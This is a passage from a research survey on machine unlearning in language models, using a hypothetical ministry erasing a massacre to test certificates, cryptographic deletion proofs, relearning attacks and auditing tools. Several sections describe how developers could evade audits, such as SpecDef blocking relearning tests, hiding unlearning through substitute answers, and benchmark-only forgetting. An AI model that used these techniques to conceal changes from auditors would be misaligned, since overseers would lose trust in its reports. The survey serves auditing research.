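Yu and colleagues then tested five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each on instructions, invented authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests, varying whether the refusals came first, second, third or last. Then they made the models unlearn the refusals. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by over 20% across the orders. Unlearning was usually slowest when the refusals came last. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model,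 the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals came first and by 2.9 when they came last.

A smaller experiment is more worrying for anyone who wants to know what a model has lost. Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of the same harmful answer, along with a refusal, in six orders, and made it unlearn one wording. Only that wording became unlikely in four of the orders, but both did in the other two. So if a model unlearns "the soldiers fired on the crowd", whether it can still write "troops shot the demonstrators" may depend on when it learned each sentence.

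A certificate that names the method and the forget set therefore doesn't determine what the model has lost. Two developers could truthfully issue the same certificate for models that have lost different things, and an outsider who doesn't know the order of training couldn't predict what each model had lost. This also makes it harder to blame a particular gap in a model's knowledge on bad faith.

The result doesn't cover methods that use a retain set, including representation misdirection and NPO with a retain term, or training schemes such as SISA that prepare for deletion in advance. Retraining from scratch still meets the standard. Yu and colleagues expect methods that rely on retain data to scale poorly, because the amount they need tends to grow with the variety of the data.

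For much simpler models, a developer can measure the distance from retraining directly. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) certifies that the weights about to be released lie within a declared distance of the weights that exact retraining would produce. Its main method handles a simple final layer on top of a frozen network, where a program can bound that distance without retraining. The paper distinguishes this from proving which computation ran, since a correctly executed update can still accumulate rounding errors. Cryptographers have concentrated on proving which computation ran.

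### What a cryptographic proof reveals and hides

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to show that a developer retrained a model without the data it agreed to delete. The method relies on *commitments*, which are short strings that work like sealed envelopes. Nobody can read the contents, and the developer can't change them later.

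The developer commits to the training data, to the model's weights and to a grid of ones and zeros that marks what to delete. In the simplest case the grid has one bit per example, 1 for keep and 0 for delete. The owner of the data privately names the items, the developer publishes a commitment to the bits, and the owner checks and signs it. The developer then retrains from scratch, multiplying each example's error by its bit. For linear regression, the gradient for a weight becomes

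(1/N̂) · Σᵢ xᵢ · bᵢ · (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

where bᵢ is the bit for example i, yᵢ − ŷᵢ is the model's error on it, and N̂ is the number of examples with a bit of 1. An example with a bit of 0 contributes nothing. Finally, the developer publishes a commitment to the new weights and a proof that they came from the committed data and bits through the agreed procedure.

The public learns that this happened, but not what the data or weights are, which items the developer deleted, or how many. Owners who delete nothing also get a committed grid, filled with ones, that looks like any other from outside.

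An earlier design by Eisenhofer and colleagues made more information public. It put a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each deleted item on a public list, which exposed the number of deletions and their positions in the dataset. Wang and colleagues consider this a privacy leak, and it is one for a patient withdrawing medical records. But if the system hashes plain texts, a historian with an exact copy of the commission's report could compute its hash and look for it on the list, which the newer design makes impossible.

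To prevent forging, Wang and colleagues select batches using random numbers that outsiders can check, instead of letting the developer choose. This doesn't help if the dataset holds another example with almost the same gradient as the deleted one, so the developer must also prove whether any example in a batch comes that close. The direct remedy is to delete those examples as well, but Wang and colleagues warn that this could infringe other owners' rights and let malicious owners keep legitimate data out of training. It could also erase corroborating historical evidence. If two witnesses independently describe the same shooting, their accounts may well produce similar gradients, and deleting one would then mean deleting the other.

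Wang and colleagues tested their method on models far smaller than a language model. They timed a single training step on at most 50 examples, using a linear regression and a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. The developer produced the 192-byte proof in less than a second, and the verifier checked it in 0.2 seconds. Proving takes more computation as the number of training steps grows, and the method requires full retraining. *ZK-APEX* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to approximate unlearning instead.

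### A valid proof that a massacre is gone

Suppose engineers make these proofs practical to compute. A state archive has supplied 400 files for training, and the ministry in charge of it asks the developer to delete the 12 that record a massacre. The ministry owns the data, so it is entitled to ask. The developer sets the bits for those 12 files to zero, retrains and publishes a proof, which is valid because the developer did retrain without the files. If a laboratory withdrew 12 files on pathogens, the public would see a proof of the same size and form, because the retraining multiplies each withdrawn file's contribution by zero, whatever the file contains.

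Other features designed to protect people would also serve the ministry. Wang and colleagues let the developer combine each new grid with the previous one so that a zero can never turn back into a one. This stops a developer from quietly restoring a patient's record, but it would also stop a later government from restoring the 12 files unless the developer started again with a new commitment. The system can also change the labels in a classifier's training data, which Wang and colleagues intend for correcting mistakes. A developer could use this to change the label on archive photographs from "massacre" to "riot" and prove that it had made the change correctly.

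The proof covers only the listed files. The dangerous knowledge about pathogens may also be in other owners' files, so a safety team couldn't treat a valid proof as evidence that the model no longer has it.

Secrecy is also a goal in recent work on language models. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compares eleven unlearning methods on how well they forget, how well they preserve other abilities, how well they hide whether a text was in the training data, and whether they leave verifiable evidence of deletion. No method did well on all four. The paper proposes adding a signal that lets an auditor with internal access tell deleted texts from retained ones, and suppressing that signal in the answers the public sees. This makes sense for medical records, where a public signal could reveal whose data the model once contained. But if the ministry appoints the auditor, the public cannot find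 out that the developer deleted the 12 files.

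## Experiments on how completely, and how widely, knowledge is removed

Even a valid proof of deletion does not show what the model still knows, so researchers also have to test the model itself. They have done this for dangerous biology, news articles, novels, invented families and real people. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes knowledge of both a real political event, such as a massacre, and a hazardous topic from the same model. For now, these experiments apply to the propaganda ministry's request only by analogy, and some of the analogies are much closer than others.

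### What a low WMDP score means

Most of the evidence on safety unlearning comes from Li and colleagues' WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) test. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology (1,273 of them), cybersecurity and chemistry. Researchers usually give the model WMDP before and after unlearning, along with MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. They hope the WMDP score will fall to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while the MMLU score hardly changes.

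Picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried a loss that directly lowered the model's score for the correct word. The model stopped recalling the harmful answer but could still recognize it among the options. They regard recognition as much less harmful than recall, which is reasonable for knowledge about pathogens. For knowledge about a massacre, the same result would be worse than it looks, because a model that could pick the right date from four options but never mentioned the massacre would pass a multiple-choice audit. A student who had never heard of the massacre would learn nothing about it from the model.

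### Bringing the knowledge back

A low score also doesn't show whether the knowledge has left the weights, so researchers use relearning tests. By 2024 they had strong evidence that models easily regain unlearned knowledge. Deeb and Roger trained unlearned models on some facts and then tested them on other facts from the same field. The models recovered those other facts too, without being retrained on them, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

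Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, repeated the exercise on ten defenses, most of them unlearning methods applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They retrained each model until it scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions, trying five learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. All ten defenses failed at one or more of these rates. The table shows how many steps four of the models needed at three of the rates, averaged over three runs. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) is a method that simulates such retraining attacks during unlearning.

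| Model | Score before retraining | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 93 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |
| RMU | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | 40 steps | 23 steps |
| NPO | 28% | 51% after 510 steps | 66 steps | 46 steps |
| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 126 steps | 66 steps |

TAR appears to remove knowledge almost permanently at the lowest learning rate, but it fails after about 126 steps at five times that rate. A developer who tested only one learning rate could therefore honestly publish either result.

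The model without unlearning started at 48% and still needed 30 steps at the middle rate, so part of the retraining only taught the model the test. The RMU model started at 26% but needed only ten more steps. The gap should have been much larger if unlearning had removed this biology from the weights, so RMU seems to have suppressed the knowledge instead.

That is bad for a safety team, because anyone who has the weights can do the retraining, but it might help a historian. If Deeb and Roger's result held for events, a historian could train a censored model on ten surviving witness accounts and perhaps recover details from an eleventh that only the model had seen. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would be hard to tell a recovered detail from an invented one.

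### Leaving the material out from the start

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering training data makes a model's safeguards resistant to tampering. Rosati and colleagues included its strictly filtered model in their relearning test. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the filtered model reached only 48% after 510 steps, whereas the RMU model passed 60% after 30 steps. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the filtered model passed 60% after about 126 steps, roughly twice as many as TAR needed. The comparison is rough because the filtered model was trained separately, and even its unfiltered counterpart hardly learned at rates below 10⁻⁵. Still, filtering clearly slowed relearning without preventing it.

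The filtered model also started at 41%, far above chance. Presumably it worked out some answers from ordinary biology, or from clues in the wording of the questions. A model can't work out a historical event this way, so filtering may remove knowledge of a massacre more completely than knowledge of a hazard, provided the filter catches every account of the massacre.

### When a relearning test misleads

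Rosati and colleagues also built a defense, SpecDef, which withstood every learning rate they tried. It leaves the knowledge in the model but makes the weights very hard to train. Each layer stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers by a large number, then adds layers that shrink the result back, so the model's answers stay the same.

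A one-weight model shows why this blocks training. Suppose the output is 2x, and SpecDef rewrites it as 0.0001 × 20,000x. With x = 1, an error of 1 and a learning rate of one millionth, one step of plain gradient descent would move the original weight by one millionth. In the rewritten model, the gradient for the small weight is 20,000, so a step at the same learning rate moves that weight by 0.02 and the output by 400. Real models broke down in much the same way, usually within about ten steps when the multiplier was 10,000.

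An attacker who understands the method can undo it. Rosati and colleagues prove that splitting each layer into k layers reduces the largest singular value to its k-th root. If that value is 10,000 in each of five layers, splitting each layer in two reduces it to 100 and adds five layers to the model, and splitting each in four reduces it to 10 and adds fifteen.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on relearning to tell removal from suppression. A developer could suppress a model's knowledge of a massacre, apply SpecDef and let outsiders try to bring the knowledge back, and they would fail even though it was still there. However, SpecDef slows training on every subject, so the outsiders would probably notice that the model also couldn't learn unrelated facts, such as football results.

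A model may also fail to relearn because unlearning has severely damaged it. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained unlearned copies of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model regained 27 percentage points on the forgotten questions after RMU and 30 after a variant called Adaptive-RMU. After gradient ascent, it regained almost nothing because its performance had already collapsed on every subject.

### A method that may really remove facts

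Sondej and Yang report much more durable results and offer an explanation for the usual failures. A method can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by weakening the link between France and Paris, but also by weakening the meaning of "capital" or the expectation that a name comes next. They found that an update against the Paris fact affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. An attacker who then trains on related text repairs the shared parts, which restores the Paris fact.

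Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), finds directions that activations share across many texts and removes them before each update. If an activation is (5, 3) and the shared direction is (1, 0), removing the component along that direction leaves (0, 3), and the update uses only this remainder. They removed the average and 24 other directions from the activations, and 36 directions from the gradients.

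They then tested CIR as Deeb and Roger had, retraining Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the facts for 100 passes and asking about the other 20%. CIR lowered accuracy after the attack over 30 times as much as the best rival method did, with a thirtieth of the damage to general performance. The ratio is that large partly because the rival method lowered accuracy so little. In 50 runs, they also found that unlearning stayed robust only while the loss on retained text rose by less than 0.1%, and that anything unlearned after that point usually came back.

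Rosati and colleagues did not test CIR among their ten defenses, so it is unclear whether it would withstand the same range of learning rates. If it does, it would be useful to censors as well as safety teams. CIR needs less than three seconds of processor time per fact, so a developer could unlearn fifty facts about a massacre in under three minutes, with little other damage to the model and no quick way to restore the facts.

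### Damage to neighboring knowledge

The more often honest safety work destroys neighboring knowledge, the weaker a gap in a model's history is as evidence of censorship.

Ataee and Triantafillou built TRIAGE to measure how far such damage spreads. They applied it to 12 methods and four language models, using three kinds of text. For hazardous knowledge, the forget texts cover dangerous biology and hacking, the adjacent texts come from the same fields but should survive, and the generic texts come from Wikipedia. For each weight i, TRIAGE calculates

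F_i = average over texts of (∂L/∂θ_i)²

where L is the loss and θ_i is the weight. F_i is large if a small change in that weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts those texts. The program lists F_i for all the weights it examines, before and after unlearning, and reports how far the list has moved as a percentage of its original length. With just two weights, a move from (3, 4) to (3, 3.65) is a distance of 0.35 on a list of length 5, so the shift is 7%.

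Ataee and Triantafillou stress that a shift could come from removal, suppression or a change in how the model expresses what it knows, so a shift of 7% doesn't mean that the model lost 7% of its knowledge. They therefore also measured accuracy, using MMLU questions on virology, college biology and computer security for the adjacent fields. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with 95% margins of error on the first two shifts.

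| Method | Shift on forget texts | Shift on adjacent texts | Shift on generic texts | Accuracy lost on forget questions | Accuracy lost on adjacent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05 ± 0.32% | 6.04 ± 1.19% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43 ± 0.18% | 6.62 ± 1.11% | 0.50% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| NPO | 6.06 ± 1.49% | 12.24 ± 5.11% | 1.85% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 7.60 ± 1.88% | 17.82 ± 2.09% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
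| Gradient ascent | 4.17 ± 2.65% | 6.86 ± 4.84% | 15.26% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

RMU is the only one of the 12 that Ataee and Triantafillou class as "partially localized" on this model, meaning that it changed the target more than its surroundings. But the difference is only 1.01 points (7.05 ± 0.32 for the target and 6.04 ± 1.19 for its surroundings). If the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(0.32² + 1.19²), or about 1.23, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 2.2. Ataee and Triantafillou call the gap "real but modest", but these numbers don't establish that it is real.

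Adaptive-RMU gets the other label because it shifted the adjacent texts slightly more than the forget texts (6.62 against 6.43). That 0.19 difference is well within the error, so the different labels don't reflect a clear difference in where the two methods act. The methods differ more clearly in their effect on accuracy. With RMU, the model lost about 48% of its accuracy on the forget questions and 28% on the adjacent ones, while Adaptive-RMU damaged both nearly equally. A developer who uses RMU to unlearn dangerous biology should expect the model to lose a good deal of ordinary biology too.

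The two kinds of measurement can differ widely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a substitute answer such as a refusal, shifted the model's internal representations of adjacent texts by almost 18%, well beyond the error. But accuracy on adjacent questions fell by less than 7%. Across all 12 methods, the gap in shifts and the gap in accuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.13). The internal change may be harmless, or it may be damage that those questions don't detect.

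The results also depend on what is being unlearned. When Ataee and Triantafillou used NPO to unlearn passages from books, the forget texts shifted by 13.29% and the adjacent texts by only 0.03%. A subject with a clear boundary, like the plot of one fictional series, may be much easier to remove than an area of biology. Most methods produced almost no shift on news articles, which seem closer to real events. This could mean that the model needed little change to forget particular articles, or that unlearning had failed.

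### How the damage fades with distance

One adjacent category is still crude, since it puts a neighboring virus in the same group as a textbook on cells. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured the damage at many distances instead. They extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, ranked the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles for each one, and had a language model write questions from those articles. This gave 352,961 questions. If U(θ, c) is the model's accuracy on topic c before unlearning and U(θ′, c) its accuracy afterwards, the damage at distance x is

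R(x) = average of U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c) over topics c at distance x

A model that falls from 80% to 65% on topics at some distance has R = 0.15 there.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. All eight did the most damage near the target and generally less further away, but the curves had different shapes. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that is ignorant of the subject, performance recovered smoothly with distance. TAR and a method based on gradient ascent did severe damage at every distance. ELM's curve was nearly the same on four families of model, so they treat the curve as a property of the method. This seems to conflict with TRIAGE, in which RMU changed class from one model to another, though TRIAGE classifies internal shifts and RippleBench scores answers.

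They also found that accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same or neighboring topics, a difference they call the "bomb-next-door" gap. Unlearning had apparently suppressed particular phrasings more than the ideas behind them. A developer could therefore report that a model had almost completely forgotten a hazard, even though it would still explain the hazard if asked a little differently.

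Some of these targets lie very close to historical topics. One of the 584 topics is the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. Its seven nearest neighbors include the 2003 ricin letters, the 1995 bombings in France, and Bruce Edwards Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax attacks. Since damage is greatest near the target, safety unlearning could plausibly weaken a model's knowledge of all three without anyone intending it. The published curves average over all topics, so they don't show how much of this history the models lost.

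RippleBench would also work less well for obscure events. Rinberg and colleagues warn that Wikipedia's coverage is uneven and Western-centric, so how related an article is at a given rank depends on the topic. The 400th-closest article to influenza may still be about viruses, while the 50th-closest to the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be off the subject. An auditor looking for damage to knowledge related to a village shooting would have few closely related articles to test.

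### Damage to truthfulness

Unlearning can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with vectors that correspond to concepts such as truthfulness. They trained models to unlearn the same hazardous knowledge, then tested them on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

Pushing Zephyr-7B toward truthfulness raised its score on one part of the truthfulness test from 55% to 62%, while removing the truthfulness component lowered it to 40%. The WMDP score dropped from 54% to 28% in one case and 33% in the other, so both would look like successful safety work by that measure. Unlearning with another vector made Mistral-7B more inclined to see things positively, and the share of negative film reviews it labeled correctly fell from 95% to 55%.

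This is unlikely to happen by accident. By their theorem, a random vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions has about a 1% chance or less of aligning with a given concept by more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. But a developer could do it on purpose, and the WMDP score would not reveal it. A model that misreads criticism as praise would be an unreliable source on an inquiry's findings.

### Facts that a model can work out again

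For events, the closest experiments are probably those on *deep unlearning*, which requires that a model can no longer deduce the target fact from the facts it retains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea using invented families. Suppose a model unlearns that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, it can still deduce the answer under the paper's rules.

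They define a minimal deep unlearning set U* as a smallest group of facts whose loss makes the target impossible to deduce, in the sense that no member could be left out. There may be several such sets. If U is the set of facts that a method actually removes, then

recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

for whichever U* gives the highest value. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside U* that survive. In the Flores example, U* could contain the target and the marriage. A method that removed only the target would have a recall of 1/2.

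The test used 100 fictitious people, 700 facts about them and 48 rules of family logic. Wu and colleagues taught these facts to four models, then tried to remove 55 of them, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. No method reached both 0.8 recall and 0.8 accuracy on average. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, which kept only 77% of the other facts once recall passed 0.8.

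Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, studied the same question with larger models and facts from the Harry Potter novels. As targets, they chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths, where a path is a chain of other facts from which the model could infer the target. They compared three forget sets. One contained only the targets, another added every supporting fact they had found, and the third added just enough supporting facts to break each path. The results below are for Gemma4-31B with NPO and a retain term.

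| Forget set | Paths weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | General knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.762 | 0.778 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.748 | 0.662 |
| Targets and selected supporting facts | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.744 |

Unlearning only the targets left most of the paths usable. Unlearning every supporting fact as well broke nearly all of them, but also changed over 80% of the model's answers about nearby facts. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by barely one point. A developer could publish that score as evidence of careful work even though little of the surrounding subject was left.

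Wang and colleagues choose the smaller set by measuring the model's confidence in each fact, then finding the facts with the lowest total confidence whose removal breaks every path. If one path consists of facts with confidence 0.9 and 0.4, and a separate path has 0.7 and 0.6, then removing the 0.4 and 0.6 facts breaks both paths with a total of 1.0, compared with 2.6 for removing all four.

If this method were applied to a massacre, it would favor removing the least-known evidence. Suppose a model could infer the shooting from a famous minister's resignation and from a hospital's admission figures. If both facts lie on one path, the method would remove the hospital figures and keep the resignation, because the model's confidence in the resignation is higher. A user who asked only about well-known facts might notice nothing. This example extrapolates from novels, but the calculation doesn't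 depend on whether a fact comes from fiction.

A real event may also have too many paths for unlearning to cut them all. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of targets on Qwen3.5-27B from 50 to 200, the average share of paths weakened fell from 0.99 to 0.73. If so, a famous massacre would be harder to erase than a village shooting with three recorded facts.

### Real people, and the missing experiment

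The Real World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark (RWKU) uses real people as its unlearning targets. It supplies neither the original training texts about these people nor a retain set, so engineers have to work out what to remove. A ministry that wanted a model to forget a dissident would be in the same position.

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used RWKU to test a method called PURGE. They question the model about the target person and have GPT-4 list the names and concepts that best describe that person, keeping the top 50. The model then answers each question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it avoids everything on the list and 0 if it doesn't. Training favors answers that beat the group's average. An answer's score is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation.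 If three answers out of four avoid the list, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so those three each score about 0.6 and the fourth scores about −1.7.

PURGE reached 11% unlearning effectiveness while keeping 98% of the model's usefulness. Zaradoukas and colleagues consider this competitive with other methods, which suggests that well-known people are hard to remove without harming the model. But the reward only checks for forbidden words, so it can teach a model to avoid a subject it still knows. The reward would work the same way with a list of fifty words connected with a massacre.

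Results also depend on who assembles the forget set. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha and Allouah, 2026) started with requests to stop a model reproducing a song or book, which didn't specify the training texts responsible. Forget sets built by searching for relevant texts didn't suppress the requested works selectively. A more elaborate procedure, designed with the evaluation in mind, almost eliminated the requested passages but also suppressed many that nobody had asked to remove. A request to forget "the events in the square" is less definite than a request to forget one song, so it could easily remove knowledge of other events too.

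It would not be hard to run the missing experiment, which would compare a documented shooting with a laboratory procedure that appears about equally often in the training data and has a similar number of related facts. A researcher could unlearn each from a separate copy of the same model, then test whether knowledge of one returned faster and whether removing one damaged more related knowledge. If the topics were not matched in this way, a difference between a famous massacre and an obscure protocol might only reflect how well known they were.

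The researcher would also need to test more than one language. Rinberg and colleagues used English Wikipedia and models trained mainly on English, but accounts of a massacre often exist in the language of the state and in the languages of exiles and foreign reporters. Yu and colleagues found that unlearning one wording of an answer could leave another intact, and a translation changes more than a paraphrase does. Some deletions would therefore probably not carry over to other languages, and a user who asked in the exiles' language might still get an account of the shooting. If only one commission had recorded the shooting, in one language, there would be no account in another language to find.

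## Detecting that a model has been altered, and on which topics

Unlike the researchers who ran these experiments, an auditor who downloads a released model doesn't know what the developer removed, and may not know whether the developer removed anything. The auditor has to find out whether somebody altered the model, what they altered and why. Researchers have built tools for the first two tasks. Each tool needs different inputs, such as the weights, an earlier version of the model or a list of topics to check.

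### Traces of unlearning

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to recognize traces of unlearning. They made copies of four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, then used RMU on some copies and NPO on others to remove the hazardous knowledge in WMDP.

According to Papernotes' summary, *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the original model and the unlearned copy, then trained a classifier on the answers, each labeled with the model that gave it. Half of the training questions came from WMDP and half from MMLU, the broad knowledge test. One version of the classifier uses only the text of an answer. The other uses the activations just before the model computes its next-word probabilities, so an auditor needs the weights or special access to use it.

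NPO was easy to detect because it makes a model's writing worse in general. The text classifier was correct on 99–100% of Zephyr-7B's answers. RMU is subtler. Wizwand's benchmark table *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* covers questions that mostly have nothing to do with weapons. Guessing would get 50%, and the table lists the text classifier's accuracy as 53.7% for Zephyr-7B, 78.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, 76.9% for Qwen2.5-14B and 95.8% for Yi-34B. Accuracy was generally above 90% when the classifier used activations.

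Chen and colleagues report detecting altered models with over 90% accuracy on unrelated prompts, and finding stronger traces in larger models. For RMU, detection from text exceeds 90% on those prompts only on the largest model. The claim about size rests on four models, each from a different family, and the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 8-billion one.

But these figures are for single answers, and an auditor can ask many questions. If a classifier is right 79% of the time on both kinds of model and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 answers would be right about 98.5% of the time. Real errors are probably correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

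The auditor also needs examples to train the classifier on. If the developer never released the original model, the auditor has to get them from a different model. Chen and colleagues' conference poster reports that detection generalizes well across models. But Wizwand's *RMU-unlearning detection Qwen2.5-14B (test)* lists four detectors trained on different models, with scores of 99.5%, 98.5%, 95.4% and 49.0%. The last score is no better than chance and probably belongs to the detector trained on Llama-3.1-8B, since Papernotes reports that Llama detectors transfer poorly. An auditor with no original model to check against might not notice such a failure.

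All the unlearned copies had hazardous knowledge removed, so nobody knows whether the classifier would detect the removal of a massacre. I expect it would if the trace comes mainly from the method, because RMU pushes activations toward a random point whatever the subject. But then the trace would reveal little about which subject was removed, and the classifier would flag a model whose developer had openly removed weapons biology whether or not the massacre had been removed too.

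### Identifying the unlearned question

In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what a model had unlearned. They built 258 unlearned models, evaluated four unlearning methods and identified forget-set examples with up to 99% accuracy. *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), a version of the work written for a Stanford course, explains how the test works. Most of their results come from one method, gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a retain term.

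The experiments used Llama-2-7B and usually made it unlearn a single question and answer, about either an invented author or a real public figure. Unlearning trained only small extra layers, called LoRA adapters, and left the model's own weights unchanged. The auditor receives the unlearned model and a list of questions, exactly one of which is the target.

The auditor calculates the gradient of the loss for each question. Unlearning raises the loss steeply around the target but barely changes it for neighboring questions, so the gradient around the target tends to be unusually large, especially in the adapters. The auditor scores each question by dividing the size of the gradient in the adapters by its size in the rest of the model. For example, if the gradient for one question is 6 in the adapters and 4 elsewhere, its score is 1.5. If the sizes for another question are 3 and 4, its score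 is 0.75, and the auditor picks the first question.

The table shows how often the first guess was right with five candidates, where chance is 20%.

| What the auditor compares | Access needed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The answers, as judged by GPT-4 | Answers | 22.5% |
| The loss (best version) | Output probabilities | 22.7% |
| The loss before and after unlearning | Output probabilities of both models | 49.3% |
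| Size of the whole gradient | Weights | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the adapters relative to the rest | Weights, with adapters separate | 99.0% |

The best test still found the target 98% of the time among 1,000 questions. Mou and colleagues also tried it on 30 models with no ready-made list of questions. They scored a set of public figures, kept the top three, and then scored every question about those three. This picked the right question out of 2,878 in 90% of cases. The auditor still has to supply the topics, and wouldn't think to include a village shooting they had never heard of.

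The 99% figure also depends on the adapters. A developer can merge them into the main weights before release, and an auditor without the original model could not then easily separate them. When the test used gradients from outside the adapters, it found the target only 33% of the time. Mou and colleagues expect their test to work when engineers train all the weights, but they did not try this.

A more basic limitation is that the test assumes one question on the list is the target. It ranks the candidates, so some question would come first even if the auditor ran it on an untouched model. Mou and colleagues report how often the test finds the target, but not how often it gives a false alarm.

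Some of their results should encourage an auditor who is checking whether a massacre has been erased from a model. When they unlearned 20 questions on a topic instead of one, the target's lead over the other candidates grew about twentyfold. A ministry that wants to remove a whole event would need to unlearn many questions, so it would probably leave a clearer trace. However, Mou and colleagues suggest that developers could hide unlearning better by training the model on plausible alternatives instead of removing the fact.

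### Facts that somebody has rewritten

Knowledge editing similarly changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tested whether a classifier could tell edited facts from ones the model learned in ordinary training. The experiment used two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, and four editing methods. For each fact, the classifier received the model's activations and its 1,000 most probable next words.

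The classifier's performance depended heavily on the editing method. The F1 score combines the share of flagged facts that were edits with the share of edits that the classifier caught. It was 98% for one set of facts edited with a method called ROME, but only 54% for a set edited with MEND. On the unedited models, which had no edits to find, it was about 46–50%.

ROME edits are easy to detect partly because they make the model overconfident in the new answer. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045 and the edited ones 0.87. If somebody used ROME to change "massacre" to "riot", the model might give "riot" a much higher probability than it gives most other historical facts.

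The auditor needs a list of facts to check, access to activations or probabilities, and knowledge of the editing method. They don't need to know any of the real edits, because a classifier trained on practice edits to the original model worked about as well on a fine-tuned version. But when the practice edits came from a different dataset, the classifier's F1 score for detecting edits made with the MALMEN method fell as low as 7%.

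Holmov and colleagues also found a way to undo many edits. They learned a single mask, a pattern of weights to set to zero, from thousands of edits made with ROME or a related method, MEMIT. For 68–82% of edits not used in training, the mask made the original answer more likely than the edited one again. They conclude that these methods suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. An auditor who guessed the right method and layer could therefore apply such a mask to a suspect model and ask about the square again.

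### Comparing two models

*Model diffing* means comparing two models to find how they differ. The simplest version requires only their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gave both models 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, had a third model describe the differences between each pair of answers, and grouped the descriptions to find recurring patterns. This method doesn't require a list of suspected topics, but a thousand ordinary prompts are unlikely to include one about a village shooting.

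A model's activations can reveal what subject it was trained on, even when nobody asks about that subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran 10,000 random texts through a model before and after training on a narrow subject, and averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens. The researchers then translated this average into words or added it to the model's activations as it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the translation gave words such as "culinary", and adding the average made the model write recipes when asked for a joke about physics. An AI agent given these clues identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

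This would be very useful against a ministry that trained a model on false accounts of a massacre. But the experiments didn't cover unlearning, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the signal. Many unlearning methods already use a retain set, which may have the same effect.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested unlearned models. They subtract the base model's weights from those of the altered model and find the directions in which the difference changes activations most. They then measure how closely each new question's activations align with each direction, and flag the question if any alignment is a new high or low. Among n ordinary questions in random order, the chance that the last sets a new high or low in one direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the rate of false alarms is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions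 at their settings, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 questions, though the real rate may be much lower.

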